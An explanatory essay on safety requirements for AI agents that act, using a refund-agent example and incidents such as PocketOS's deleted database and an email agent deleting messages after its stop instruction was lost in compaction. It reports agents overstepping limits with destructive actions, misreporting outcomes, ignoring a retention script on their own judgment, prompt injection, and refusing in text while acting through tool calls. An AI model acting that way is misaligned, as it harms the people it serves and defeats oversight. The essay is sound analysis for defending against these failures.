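# Safety of AI systems that take real actions: how authority and high-risk judgment shape the requirements

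## What changes when an AI system can act

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Without tools, the model can draft a message but cannot send it. From late 2023, many developers began connecting models to other software, and agents now query databases, edit code, navigate websites and, in some laboratories, move physical instruments.

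Safety work on language models first focused on the text they produce. Developers asked whether a model's answers were true and whether it would explain how to build a weapon. Those concerns remain when a model can act, but *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the question of under what conditions a particular action may acquire the authority it needs to affect an outside system. A separate problem arises when a system's assessments determine someone's medical treatment, loan or job, whether or not the system carries anything out itself.

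The example here is a customer-service agent for an online shop that can look up orders, draft refunds and pay them. Real products already do this. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) announced that agents on Amazon's customer-service platform could look up an order, process a refund and update the customer's record with no human involved. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported three more additions to the same product line.

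### One request, followed twice

Suppose a customer writes to the shop that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back.

With a text-only assistant, an employee pastes in the customer's message and gets back a polite reply and a suggestion to refund the full price. No money moves until the employee opens the order system, finds the kettle, decides that the claim looks fair, and pays the $60 refund under their own login. If the assistant had mistakenly written $600, the error would have had no effect unless the employee copied it.

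With an agent, the model receives the customer's message together with the shop's instructions and a list of tools. It plans to find the order, check the delivery date and pay. It then outputs a tool call, which is a request to carry out a single operation in another system. Here, the call names the lookup operation and the order number. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own." The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, reads the request, has the operation run and returns the result to the model. The model then produces another tool call or a final answer.

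The order record comes back showing one kettle, $60, delivered Tuesday. The model then produces a second call, for the refund operation, with an amount and a card to credit. The harness attaches a credential, a digital key that identifies the shop to the payment system, and the payment system moves the money. The model receives a confirmation as text and tells the customer that her refund is on its way.

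In the first version, the employee read the suggestion, checked it against the order, chose the figure and supplied the login, probably without noticing that these were separate jobs. In the second version, the harness takes the employee's place and runs whatever the call contains unless someone has built in a check. A shop can add a pause for human approval, but the loop does not need one to run.

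The operation an agent carries out may also differ materially from the request it received. Wu and colleagues describe how a system turns a request into an internal goal, then a plan, then one or more tool calls, and finally a concrete operation with an exact amount and recipient. "Give her the money back" could become a refund of the whole six-item order instead of just the kettle. Circumstances can also change before the payment, for instance if a colleague has already refunded the kettle by phone. Wu and colleagues use the term "execution boundary" for the last point at which something can deny a proposed action before it takes effect. The employee is that boundary when the assistant only produces text, but with an agent, someone has to have built the boundary into software.

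An agent can still go wrong after its last tool call by misreporting what it did. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of test tasks for business agents, includes a support desk task in which a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no connected tool can issue credits. In another task, a gateway rejects the agent's reply to a customer. The agent would be wrong to confirm the credit in the first task or report the reply as posted in the second, and a manager who relied on its account would believe either claim. Payment records are better evidence of a refund than the agent's message about it.

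### Principal, capability, authority, permission

In the older, legal sense of the word, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another party, called the principal, and under that party's control. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI, defining the principal as the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts. For the refund agent, the principal is the shop. The customer typing to the agent can ask for anything, but she cannot expand what the shop has allowed.

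She is still affected, and so is any other customer whose similar-looking account the agent credits or debits by mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents (Zhu and Cai, 2026), rightly distinguishes such people from the principal. They bear consequences without having delegated anything, so they need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and get it corrected.

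Three terms distinguish what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. Capability is what a system is technically able to do, whether or not anyone has allowed it. If the shop's payment tool accepts any amount, the agent has the capability to refund $5,000. Authority is what the principal has allowed. For example, the shop may have told the agent to refund up to $500. A permission is a limit or allowance that software outside the model enforces and the model cannot choose to change. If the payment service rejects every refund above $500, the shop's limit is a permission as well as an instruction.

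Being able to take an action does not give an AI agent the authority to take it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that can delete the files in a workspace does not therefore have permission to delete them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a financial research agent that can compose a valid request to a broker but is not authorized to place orders. The same paper warns against treating a prompt as a boundary. Telling a model that it is a junior support assistant may influence its behavior but does not change anything in the payment system.

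*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a transcript of a support agent with limited authority. A customer wanted an $899 monthly charge refunded, but the agent could refund no more than $500. It opened a ticket for a billing administrator and logged the conversation, as an employer would want. In the same reply, it said it had skipped a retention script because the script was unfair to the customer. The script may have been unfair, but an instruction in words constrains a model only as far as the model follows it.

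An agent's authority can also be vague. Conventional software has binary rules for who may do what, whereas agents receive much of their authority in ordinary language, such as "refund customers where reasonable." Even a numerical limit can be evaded. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) considers a support agent that could split one large refund into pieces small enough to escape approval, and it proposes tying approval to the money leaving the company, whichever tool pays it out. Some agents can also start other agents, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) holds that the new agents should generally receive only a subset of the first one's permissions.

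None of this depends on how capable the model is. Zhu and Cai observe that a strong model may have no authority, while a weak one may have broad credentials. Someone estimating what a refund agent could cost the shop would do better to start with its credentials.

### From observing to executing

An AI system can have different degrees of authority. IET EngX, an online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, lists them from lowest to highest: suggesting a change, drafting it, routing it to someone for approval, and executing it. Observing comes before these, since an agent has to read something before it can suggest anything, and drafting and routing are both forms of preparation. This gives four levels in total: observing, recommending, preparing and executing. Each level allows a failure that the previous one did not.

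An agent that only observes cannot change an order, but it can open the wrong customer's record or reveal what it finds there. It also reads text that strangers wrote. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, a support ticket contains a comment in which the customer falsely claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants text to make an agent follow a party other than its principal. At this lowest level of authority, the damage from such text is a misleading summary.

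Once the agent makes recommendations, its errors can influence decisions. An employee with forty open tickets may accept "refund in full" without looking at the order. But the employee still has to issue the refund, and typing in the amount gives them another chance to notice that it is wrong.

When an agent prepares an action for a person to approve, there is a new danger that the person will approve something other than what they have in mind. Suppose an agent fills in a refund form and an employee clicks to approve it. The agent's summary may mention a kettle while the form covers the whole order. The details may also change after the click, in which case the employee approved an earlier version.

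At the top step, the agent makes the payment itself, so an error takes effect before anyone has seen it. The agent can also repeat the error across many cases. IET EngX describes one wrong decision as noise, but calls the same decision repeated across 5,000 tickets an incident. A human clerk who misreads the returns policy will also repeat the mistake, but more slowly and with colleagues nearby who might notice.

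These steps describe what a principal has set up for a given task, so one agent can be at different steps for different tasks. The shop might let its agent pay refunds below $50 alone, prepare those up to $500 for a person to approve with a click, and only comment on anything larger. The agent may also exceed the authority the shop gave it. Zhang and colleagues open their paper with a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. The deleted emails were promotions and she lost nothing of value, but she had asked only for a recommendation. This is overreach, an action outside the authority the principal gave, whether or not it does harm.

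### Doing and judging

A system's authority to act is separate from its authority to judge, so a safeguard designed for one can be useless for the other. For example, a standing order at a bank pays the rent every month without making any judgment, while a lender may turn someone away because of a credit score, even though the scoring system can't move money.

The refund agent shows why, because it does some of each. Suppose the shop also lets it decide whether a complaint is honest. The limit caps the shop's loss at $500 per refund if the agent believes a liar, but it doesn't help an honest customer whom the agent disbelieves. Refusing her a refund requires no payment and perhaps no tool call, so a check on outgoing payments is never triggered.

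The customer may not find out, either. In another of the benchmark's support tasks, the operator instructs the agent not to tell customers that a refund was denied, and to say instead that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. A customer who is told this cannot contest the denial, because she believes the decision is still pending.

A high-risk judgment is an automated assessment that decides or strongly shapes an outcome for someone's health, safety, rights or livelihood, though laws differ on which assessments count. A refusal over a cracked kettle matters little, but refusing someone a disability benefit or a hospital bed can be the most dangerous thing a system does. Such a system can cause harm even if it cannot take actions itself, because people and institutions rely on its answers.

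### When text has effects

The same reasoning casts doubt on the contrast between text and action, and a small-claims case from British Columbia adds to that doubt. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the week, and spent the winter trying to get the difference refunded.

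In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission." He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The sum is small, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the ruling as the moment when companies' legal exposure for their chatbots took shape.

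Air Canada's chatbot could not pay Moffatt anything itself. Its words led to his financial loss and the lawsuit through human decisions. Moffatt decided to buy the tickets, and Air Canada's staff decided to refuse the refund. The staff could have reversed that refusal at any point that winter, and one of them conceded in February that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

A later episode is closer to the line between talking and acting. Hinojosa describes it in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, based on one anonymous post on a legal-advice forum. A customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour talking its chatbot up to an 80% discount, received a coupon code and placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The checkout rejected the code, but the customer paid a deposit anyway and put the code in the order comments. The owner canceled the order and returned the deposit.

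Hinojosa argues that businesses should answer for such promises under the doctrine of apparent authority, which bases liability on what a company led customers to believe its agent could do, regardless of what the company had allowed. That is a wider basis for liability than the carelessness the tribunal found in Moffatt's case, but this case is a poor test of it because the customer spent an hour coaxing the chatbot. The rejected code matters more here because it shows the effect of limiting what the chatbot could do. The chatbot produced something that looked like a coupon but had no tool for creating a valid one, so the owner had time to step in. With such a tool, the discount would have gone through at checkout and the goods might have shipped.

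On this evidence, the useful distinction is whether a person still has to do something before an AI system's output takes effect, because that person has a chance to stop it. An agent that sends an email has acted, even though an email is only words.

Testing an AI system's written replies does not establish that its actions are safe. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools and requests they ought to refuse. In every model, they found cases where the written reply declined the request while the tool calls carried it out. Newer models have since replaced those six and may do this less. Even so, a shop with a refund agent needs to test the payments the agent makes as well as the messages it writes to customers.

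## Why authority to act raises the stakes

An agent that pays refunds can lose a shop far more money than an assistant that drafts them, even when both run on the same model. Four quantities, multiplied together, give a rough estimate of the loss:

Expected loss = number of actions × chance that an action is wrong × chance that nobody catches the error before it takes effect × loss that nobody can recover afterward

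Safety engineers have long treated risk as probability times severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score agents this way in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity of the violation. A longer version of the formula also includes the number of actions and the chance of catching an error, both of which change a great deal when a system gains authority.

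Some invented figures for the refund shop show how much authority can increase losses. Suppose the model proposes a wrong refund 1% of the time, and each one paid out costs the shop an unrecoverable $40. With the text-only assistant, an employee handles 1,000 refunds a month and catches nine errors in ten, so the shop loses 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × $40, or $40 a month. If the model pays the same refunds itself with no check, the loss is $400. When the shop extends the agent to more customers and it handles 5,000 refunds a month, the loss reaches $2,000. The shop then connects a payment tool that accepts any amount, which raises the average unrecoverable loss to $200 per error. With the model's error rate unchanged, the shop now loses $10,000 a month, 250 times what it lost at the start.

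### How authority changes each factor

When an AI system can act, the number of actions rises because no person has to click to carry out each one. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyze it, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are only a proxy for use, since they count installations and miss many tools that companies host themselves. Most of the action tools served medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions also grew quickly.

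Authority can also make errors more likely. An agent with less supervision has more room to misread what a user wants, as Anthropic acknowledges in its discussion of trustworthy agents, and each extra tool adds another way to make a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated customer-service work that included refunds and cancellations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. But when the researchers ran each task five times, agents that succeeded at a task at least once often did not succeed in all five runs, so one success is weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

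Removing the employee most directly raises the third factor, the chance that nobody catches an error in time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that gets nine tasks in ten right can be useful while a person checks its work, but may not be fit to run alone if nobody can predict which tasks it will fail. Speed increases the number of actions and shortens the time in which anyone could notice a bad one.

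How much unrecoverable loss an agent can cause depends mostly on what its credentials let it access. An action is irreversible if its effects can't be undone, or if undoing them would be nearly as bad as the harm itself. A company can usually recover a refund from a known customer, with some awkwardness, but usually can't recover a transfer to a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Damage also spreads through connections between systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "cascading reliability failures," in which one agent passes on a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid. If the refund agent wrongly marks the kettle as defective, a stock agent might withdraw the whole batch and a purchasing agent might bill the supplier.

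Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, build a similar model from the rate of decisions, their average impact and the number of places where they take effect. They weight the result by the share of decisions that can change things without anyone outside substantively reversing them. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate these quantities for any real system, but it identifies the common mistake of assuming that a low error rate per action means a low overall risk.

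### Many small chances

If each action independently has a chance *p* of a serious error, the chance that *N* actions all avoid one is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one serious error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 0.1% chance per action, a run of 1,000 actions has about a 63% chance of at least one serious error (1 − 0.999^1,000).

| Chance of a serious error per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
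|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

To keep the risk of any serious error over 1,000 actions to 1%, a developer would need an error rate of about one in 100,000. A check that stops nine in ten errors moves the agent down one row of the table, but a tenfold increase in workload moves it one column to the right and cancels that gain.

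### When errors come together

The 63% figure holds only if errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another. Real agents' errors are often related, since an agent that has misread the returns policy will get every similar case wrong.

In the extreme case, all 1,000 actions depend on one shared assumption that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance of any error is then 0.1%, compared with 63% when errors are independent, but if the assumption is wrong, all 1,000 actions are wrong. The average is one error per run in both cases. If the actions instead fall into ten batches of 100, and each batch is either all right or all wrong, a run has about a 1% chance of any errors, and at least 100 if there are any. Correlation therefore makes most runs look safer but the worst ones much worse, and a company that has seen only runs without errors may have learned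 very little about its risk.

Copies of one model are likely to make the same errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The standard formula for the number of independent opinions in a group of *N* is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × correlation), so the ten copies were equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, independent opinions. Using 40 copies did not help. Mixing model families lowered the correlation to 0.40, which made ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

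This matters when one copy of a model checks another. If each copy is wrong on 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.70, both are wrong on about 0.7% of cases, so the second copy catches less than a third of the first copy's errors.

Buying models from several companies may not keep their errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures overstate how much the models share flaws, because error is measured as the forecast minus the outcome, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a related criticism of the whole literature, which is that two models that both fail on hard questions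 will agree more than chance predicts even if they share no particular flaw. Still, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied agents in financial markets, found errors more correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same one. All of this evidence comes from answers, forecasts and market decisions, so we don't yet know how strongly errors correlate when agents edit databases or pay refunds.

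Finance has already had an accident of this kind without language models. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms that followed similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Insurers worry about a repeat. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of deployments that rely on models from three providers at more than 80%. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, said in remarks reported by Tom's Hardware that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a failure at a supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. Stein's judgment that such structural risks remain mostly theoretical seems fair for language-model agents so far.

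### What a million tool calls look like

The best public evidence of what agents do with their authority comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API. It then used its own model, Claude, to review each call with the surrounding instructions and conversation, score the call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and assess whether the action was reversible and whether a person seemed to be involved.

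Most of the traffic was mundane, and nearly half was software engineering. No other field made up more than a few percent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer.

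Suppose two companies' agents each make a million calls, 0.8% of which are irreversible actions. If each agent gets one in a thousand of those 8,000 actions wrong, each company has eight errors. If the first company's irreversible actions are emails and each bad one costs $20 to fix, it loses $160. If the second company's are payments of $50,000, it loses $400,000. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. The expected-loss formula has the same weakness unless one calculates the loss separately for each type of action and then adds the results.

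Safeguards may also be weakest where they would help most. The same million calls would include 200,000 from agents with no visible safeguard, and if irreversible actions were no better protected than the rest, 1,600 of those calls would be irreversible. Developers may protect dangerous actions more carefully. But Anthropic found a person apparently involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who supervise less closely.

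These percentages are less certain than they look. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Where Anthropic could check, Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, so 73% is an upper limit, though customers may also review an agent's work where Anthropic cannot see it, which would make the figure too low. Many of the riskiest clusters looked like security evaluations, so some calls were probably tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered were executed. Sampling by call gives extra weight to long coding sessions, which involve many small edits. The data also cover only one provider from late 2025 to early 2026, and use has grown since. In a later study of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with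 coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, one of its coding agents deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, which erased the data within nine seconds.

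Accounts differ on how the agent gained access. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says it used an AWS key and then searched for the backups. Crane describes a Railway token and a single deletion that also deleted the backups. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also describes a Railway token. Crane was publicly blaming Railway at the time, so their agreement on this point is stronger evidence than a later summary.

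The first barrier was an instruction in the prompt, which nothing outside the model enforced. Crane says that both Cursor's rules and his own project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked. A similar barrier had failed the previous summer. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had wiped records on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes. A model's explanation after the fact is poor evidence of what caused its action, and this applies to the "confession" Crane emphasizes, which his agent wrote when he asked why it had deleted the data.

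Cursor can also ask a user before it runs a command. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software disasters, notes that Cursor doesn't ask about commands the user has put on a list of allowed ones. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, but The Daily WTF reasonably also blames the PocketOS team for turning such protections off.

The credential should have been the next obstacle. The agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses and did not know it could also delete stored data. He says Railway offered no way to limit a token's access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens restricted to a single project or environment. But Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process did not make that choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with access to the whole account.

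A delay would have saved the database even though the agent had that token. Someone deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to that interface. The backups Crane could see were in the same storage volume as the database, so they were deleted too. Railway had other copies offsite, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

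Crane restored what he could from a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses, his customers, rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The full data came back on Sunday, too late to prevent Saturday's disruption. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive had it restored within 30 minutes of stepping in.

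In the formula's terms, volume mattered little, because one call was enough. Nobody had a chance to catch the error, and the token gave access to the whole business. The accident also makes Anthropic's 0.8% figure harder to interpret. The same deletion was reversible through the website and apparently irreversible through the programming interface, until copies the customer did not know about made it possible to reverse. A model reading only the command could not have classified it correctly with any confidence.

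### Compared with what?

Agents also prevent harm. The activities in Anthropic's sample included fixing bugs in live web applications, alerting operators to urgent messages and responding to fire emergencies. A security fix that waits two days for approval gives attackers two more days to exploit the flaw. People make serious mistakes as well. Fortune (2026) describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, whose coding agent erased a website's live database after a setup mistake on his new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data, and he wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent."

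The harm an agent does should therefore be compared with the harm that would result if people did the same work, including harm from doing it later. In the refund shop, a clerk working alone might make twice as many errors as the model and catch half of them before paying. Over 1,000 refunds, the clerk would then lose the shop $400, the same as the unsupervised agent, and take longer.

But the shop has a third option, which is to have an employee check the model's suggestions. That arrangement lost only $40. Review is worthwhile when it prevents more expected loss than the reviewer's time and the customer's wait cost. Here it prevents $360 of loss per 1,000 refunds, or 36 cents each, and no employee can check an order for that little. If the unrecoverable loss per error were $5,000, review would be worth $45 per action, and omitting it would be reckless. The same agent, with the same error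 rate, should therefore act alone in the first case and wait for review in the second. These figures assume that reviewers catch nine in ten errors, which may be too optimistic.

Caution also has drawbacks. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over fears of errors. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if that view prevails, but weighing the friction against the risk supports it for low-stakes actions that can be undone. Days after the deletion, Crane told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day.

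Even if agents perform as well as people on average, their worst failures could be more serious. Ten copies of an agent may all misread a policy in the same way within an hour, whereas ten clerks would usually misread it in different ways and on different days. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. He offers no data for this, and people may not always stop either, especially when trying to fix an urgent problem. A proper comparison would need the rates at which engineers and agents destroy live data per thousand changes of the same kind, and neither Crane nor Railway has produced one.

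## Granting authority and enforcing its limits

PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands, but its token let it run them anyway. A principal can set a limit as a permission or state it in words, which the model has to interpret, remember and follow.

Most deployments need both instructions and enforced limits. No payment system can check whether a refund is "reasonable," so a shop has to explain to the model what that means and rely on its judgment. A cap on the amount takes no judgment, so the payment service can enforce it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, makes the same distinction between instructions, which may guide an agent, and independent controls, which have to contain it.

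### An instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an agent program running on her Mac mini, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to," according to her post, reproduced in Willison (2026). She had good reason to expect the agent to wait, because the same workflow had worked properly for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

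Yue's real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of a long task outgrows this window, the harness has a model summarize the work so far, discards the original and continues from the summary, a process engineers call compaction. Yue said her instruction was lost during compaction, and the agent began deleting email. Her screenshot shows that between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and twice told it to stop, while it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

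Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were lost. One command in the screenshot targeted everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep, so "entire" may be too strong.

Yue's explanation was one user's same-day diagnosis, but later experiments support it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the case with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, and a summarizing prompt chosen to match the incident. Their agent could list, read and delete emails, and they told it to wait for approval. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't approve any deletion, and it deleted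 emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait for approval.

The summaries lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in about 37% of them. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found nearly the same rate, 38%, in tests of seven models, and no violations when the rule survived the summary. The rise in violations was 8.3 times larger for a company's own policies than for general safety norms. A model may avoid an obviously dangerous act without a reminder, but it cannot apply a particular shop's $500 refund cap unless the cap is in its context.

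More capable models also lose rules when their context is compacted into a summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and about two were missing after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but a rule typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else. For the two models with the largest context windows, task scores barely changed with the number of compactions, so a developer watching only the scores would not have noticed the missing rules.

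A harness can instead copy the rules word for word into every new context. Chen's version brought violations back to zero and added only about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. Wang and colleagues' version preserved more than 90% of users' limits, compared with 17% for ordinary summaries. Every harness should probably do this, but an agent can still disregard a written limit. Immediately after compaction, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait, and the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. If the agent's credential had allowed it to read Yue's mail but not delete it, the same failure would have produced only error messages. Yue would have needed one more step, granting the right to delete once she had seen the list.

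### Turning a limit into a permission

Enforcement starts with giving the agent its own identity. An agent that works under an employee's login has all of her permissions, and the payment log records its refunds under her name. OpenAI recommends giving agents identities separate from those of staff and recording who started each task. The employer can then cut off a misbehaving agent without locking out the employee, and can later check on whose behalf the agent made a payment.

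That identity needs access to other systems. Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The refund agent needs to look up orders and return money that a customer has paid. It does not need to change prices, export the customer list or pay anyone new. Connecting a tool can easily grant more access than the task needs, because a single connection to a ticketing service may cover searching tickets, editing them and administering the whole service. OpenAI also warns that an update may let a read-only connector write, so the shop has to review updates as well as new tools.

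Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that permissions specify the operations an agent may carry out as well as the tool it may use, such as read-only access to particular rows of a database. Neither the token at PocketOS nor the credential in the Replit accident was limited in this way. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, points out that the Replit credential gave access to both the development database and the live one. The only protection for the live records was a freeze on changes, which was an instruction with no technical enforcement.

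Access should also expire. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents keep standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but in fields such as health care they would grant access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends. OpenAI describes a method in which each task begins with a token that records who requested the task and what it covers. The agent's software exchanges that token for a narrower, short-lived credential that works with one service. An agent that later finds the expired credential in an old file, as PocketOS's agent found a working one, can't use it.

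An agent with a narrow, short-lived credential can still pay the wrong person or the wrong amount, so the payment service has to check both. For the kettle refund, the service could cap the amount at the order's price, allow refunds only to the card that paid, and stop all refunds after a set daily total. OpenAI advises placing such controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, because a check inside the agent's own software can't stop a payment that bypasses that software.

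Limits on the amount and recipient of a payment can miss commitments that nobody authorized. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is approved and the price is under the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. No payment threshold would catch this, so the company needs a separate rule that sends any new commitment to a person.

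The last control checks, just before an action runs, that it is still the action that was approved. The UT Austin slides describe how to build this check. The agent prepares an exact request, which for the shop might be to refund $60 to the card used for the kettle, provided nobody has refunded it already. Software computes a digest of the request, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the request changes. The approval records that digest, the approver's name, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a single-use code. Just before paying, the system recomputes the digest and looks up the order again. If the amount is different, or a colleague has since refunded the kettle by phone, the payment stops and the agent has to prepare a new request for approval.

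Wu and colleagues built a small version of such a check for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single authorization. Exactly one attempt succeeded every time, so in this setup a repeated request could not trigger a second payment. They tested one type of transfer, with records kept in memory, and do not claim that the software is ready for real payments. A check of this kind guarantees that the system runs what the approver approved, but only if every payment has to pass through it. It cannot establish that the approver understood the request.

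### Passing authority down a chain

When an agent hands part of its task to another agent, its limits have to be passed on too. Stated limits are easily lost in these handoffs. If each handoff preserved a limit 90% of the time, the limit would survive three handoffs only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Tomašev and colleagues add that current systems tend to carry out any request that does not trigger a hard prohibition. A small misunderstanding by one agent can therefore pass through the next two unquestioned.

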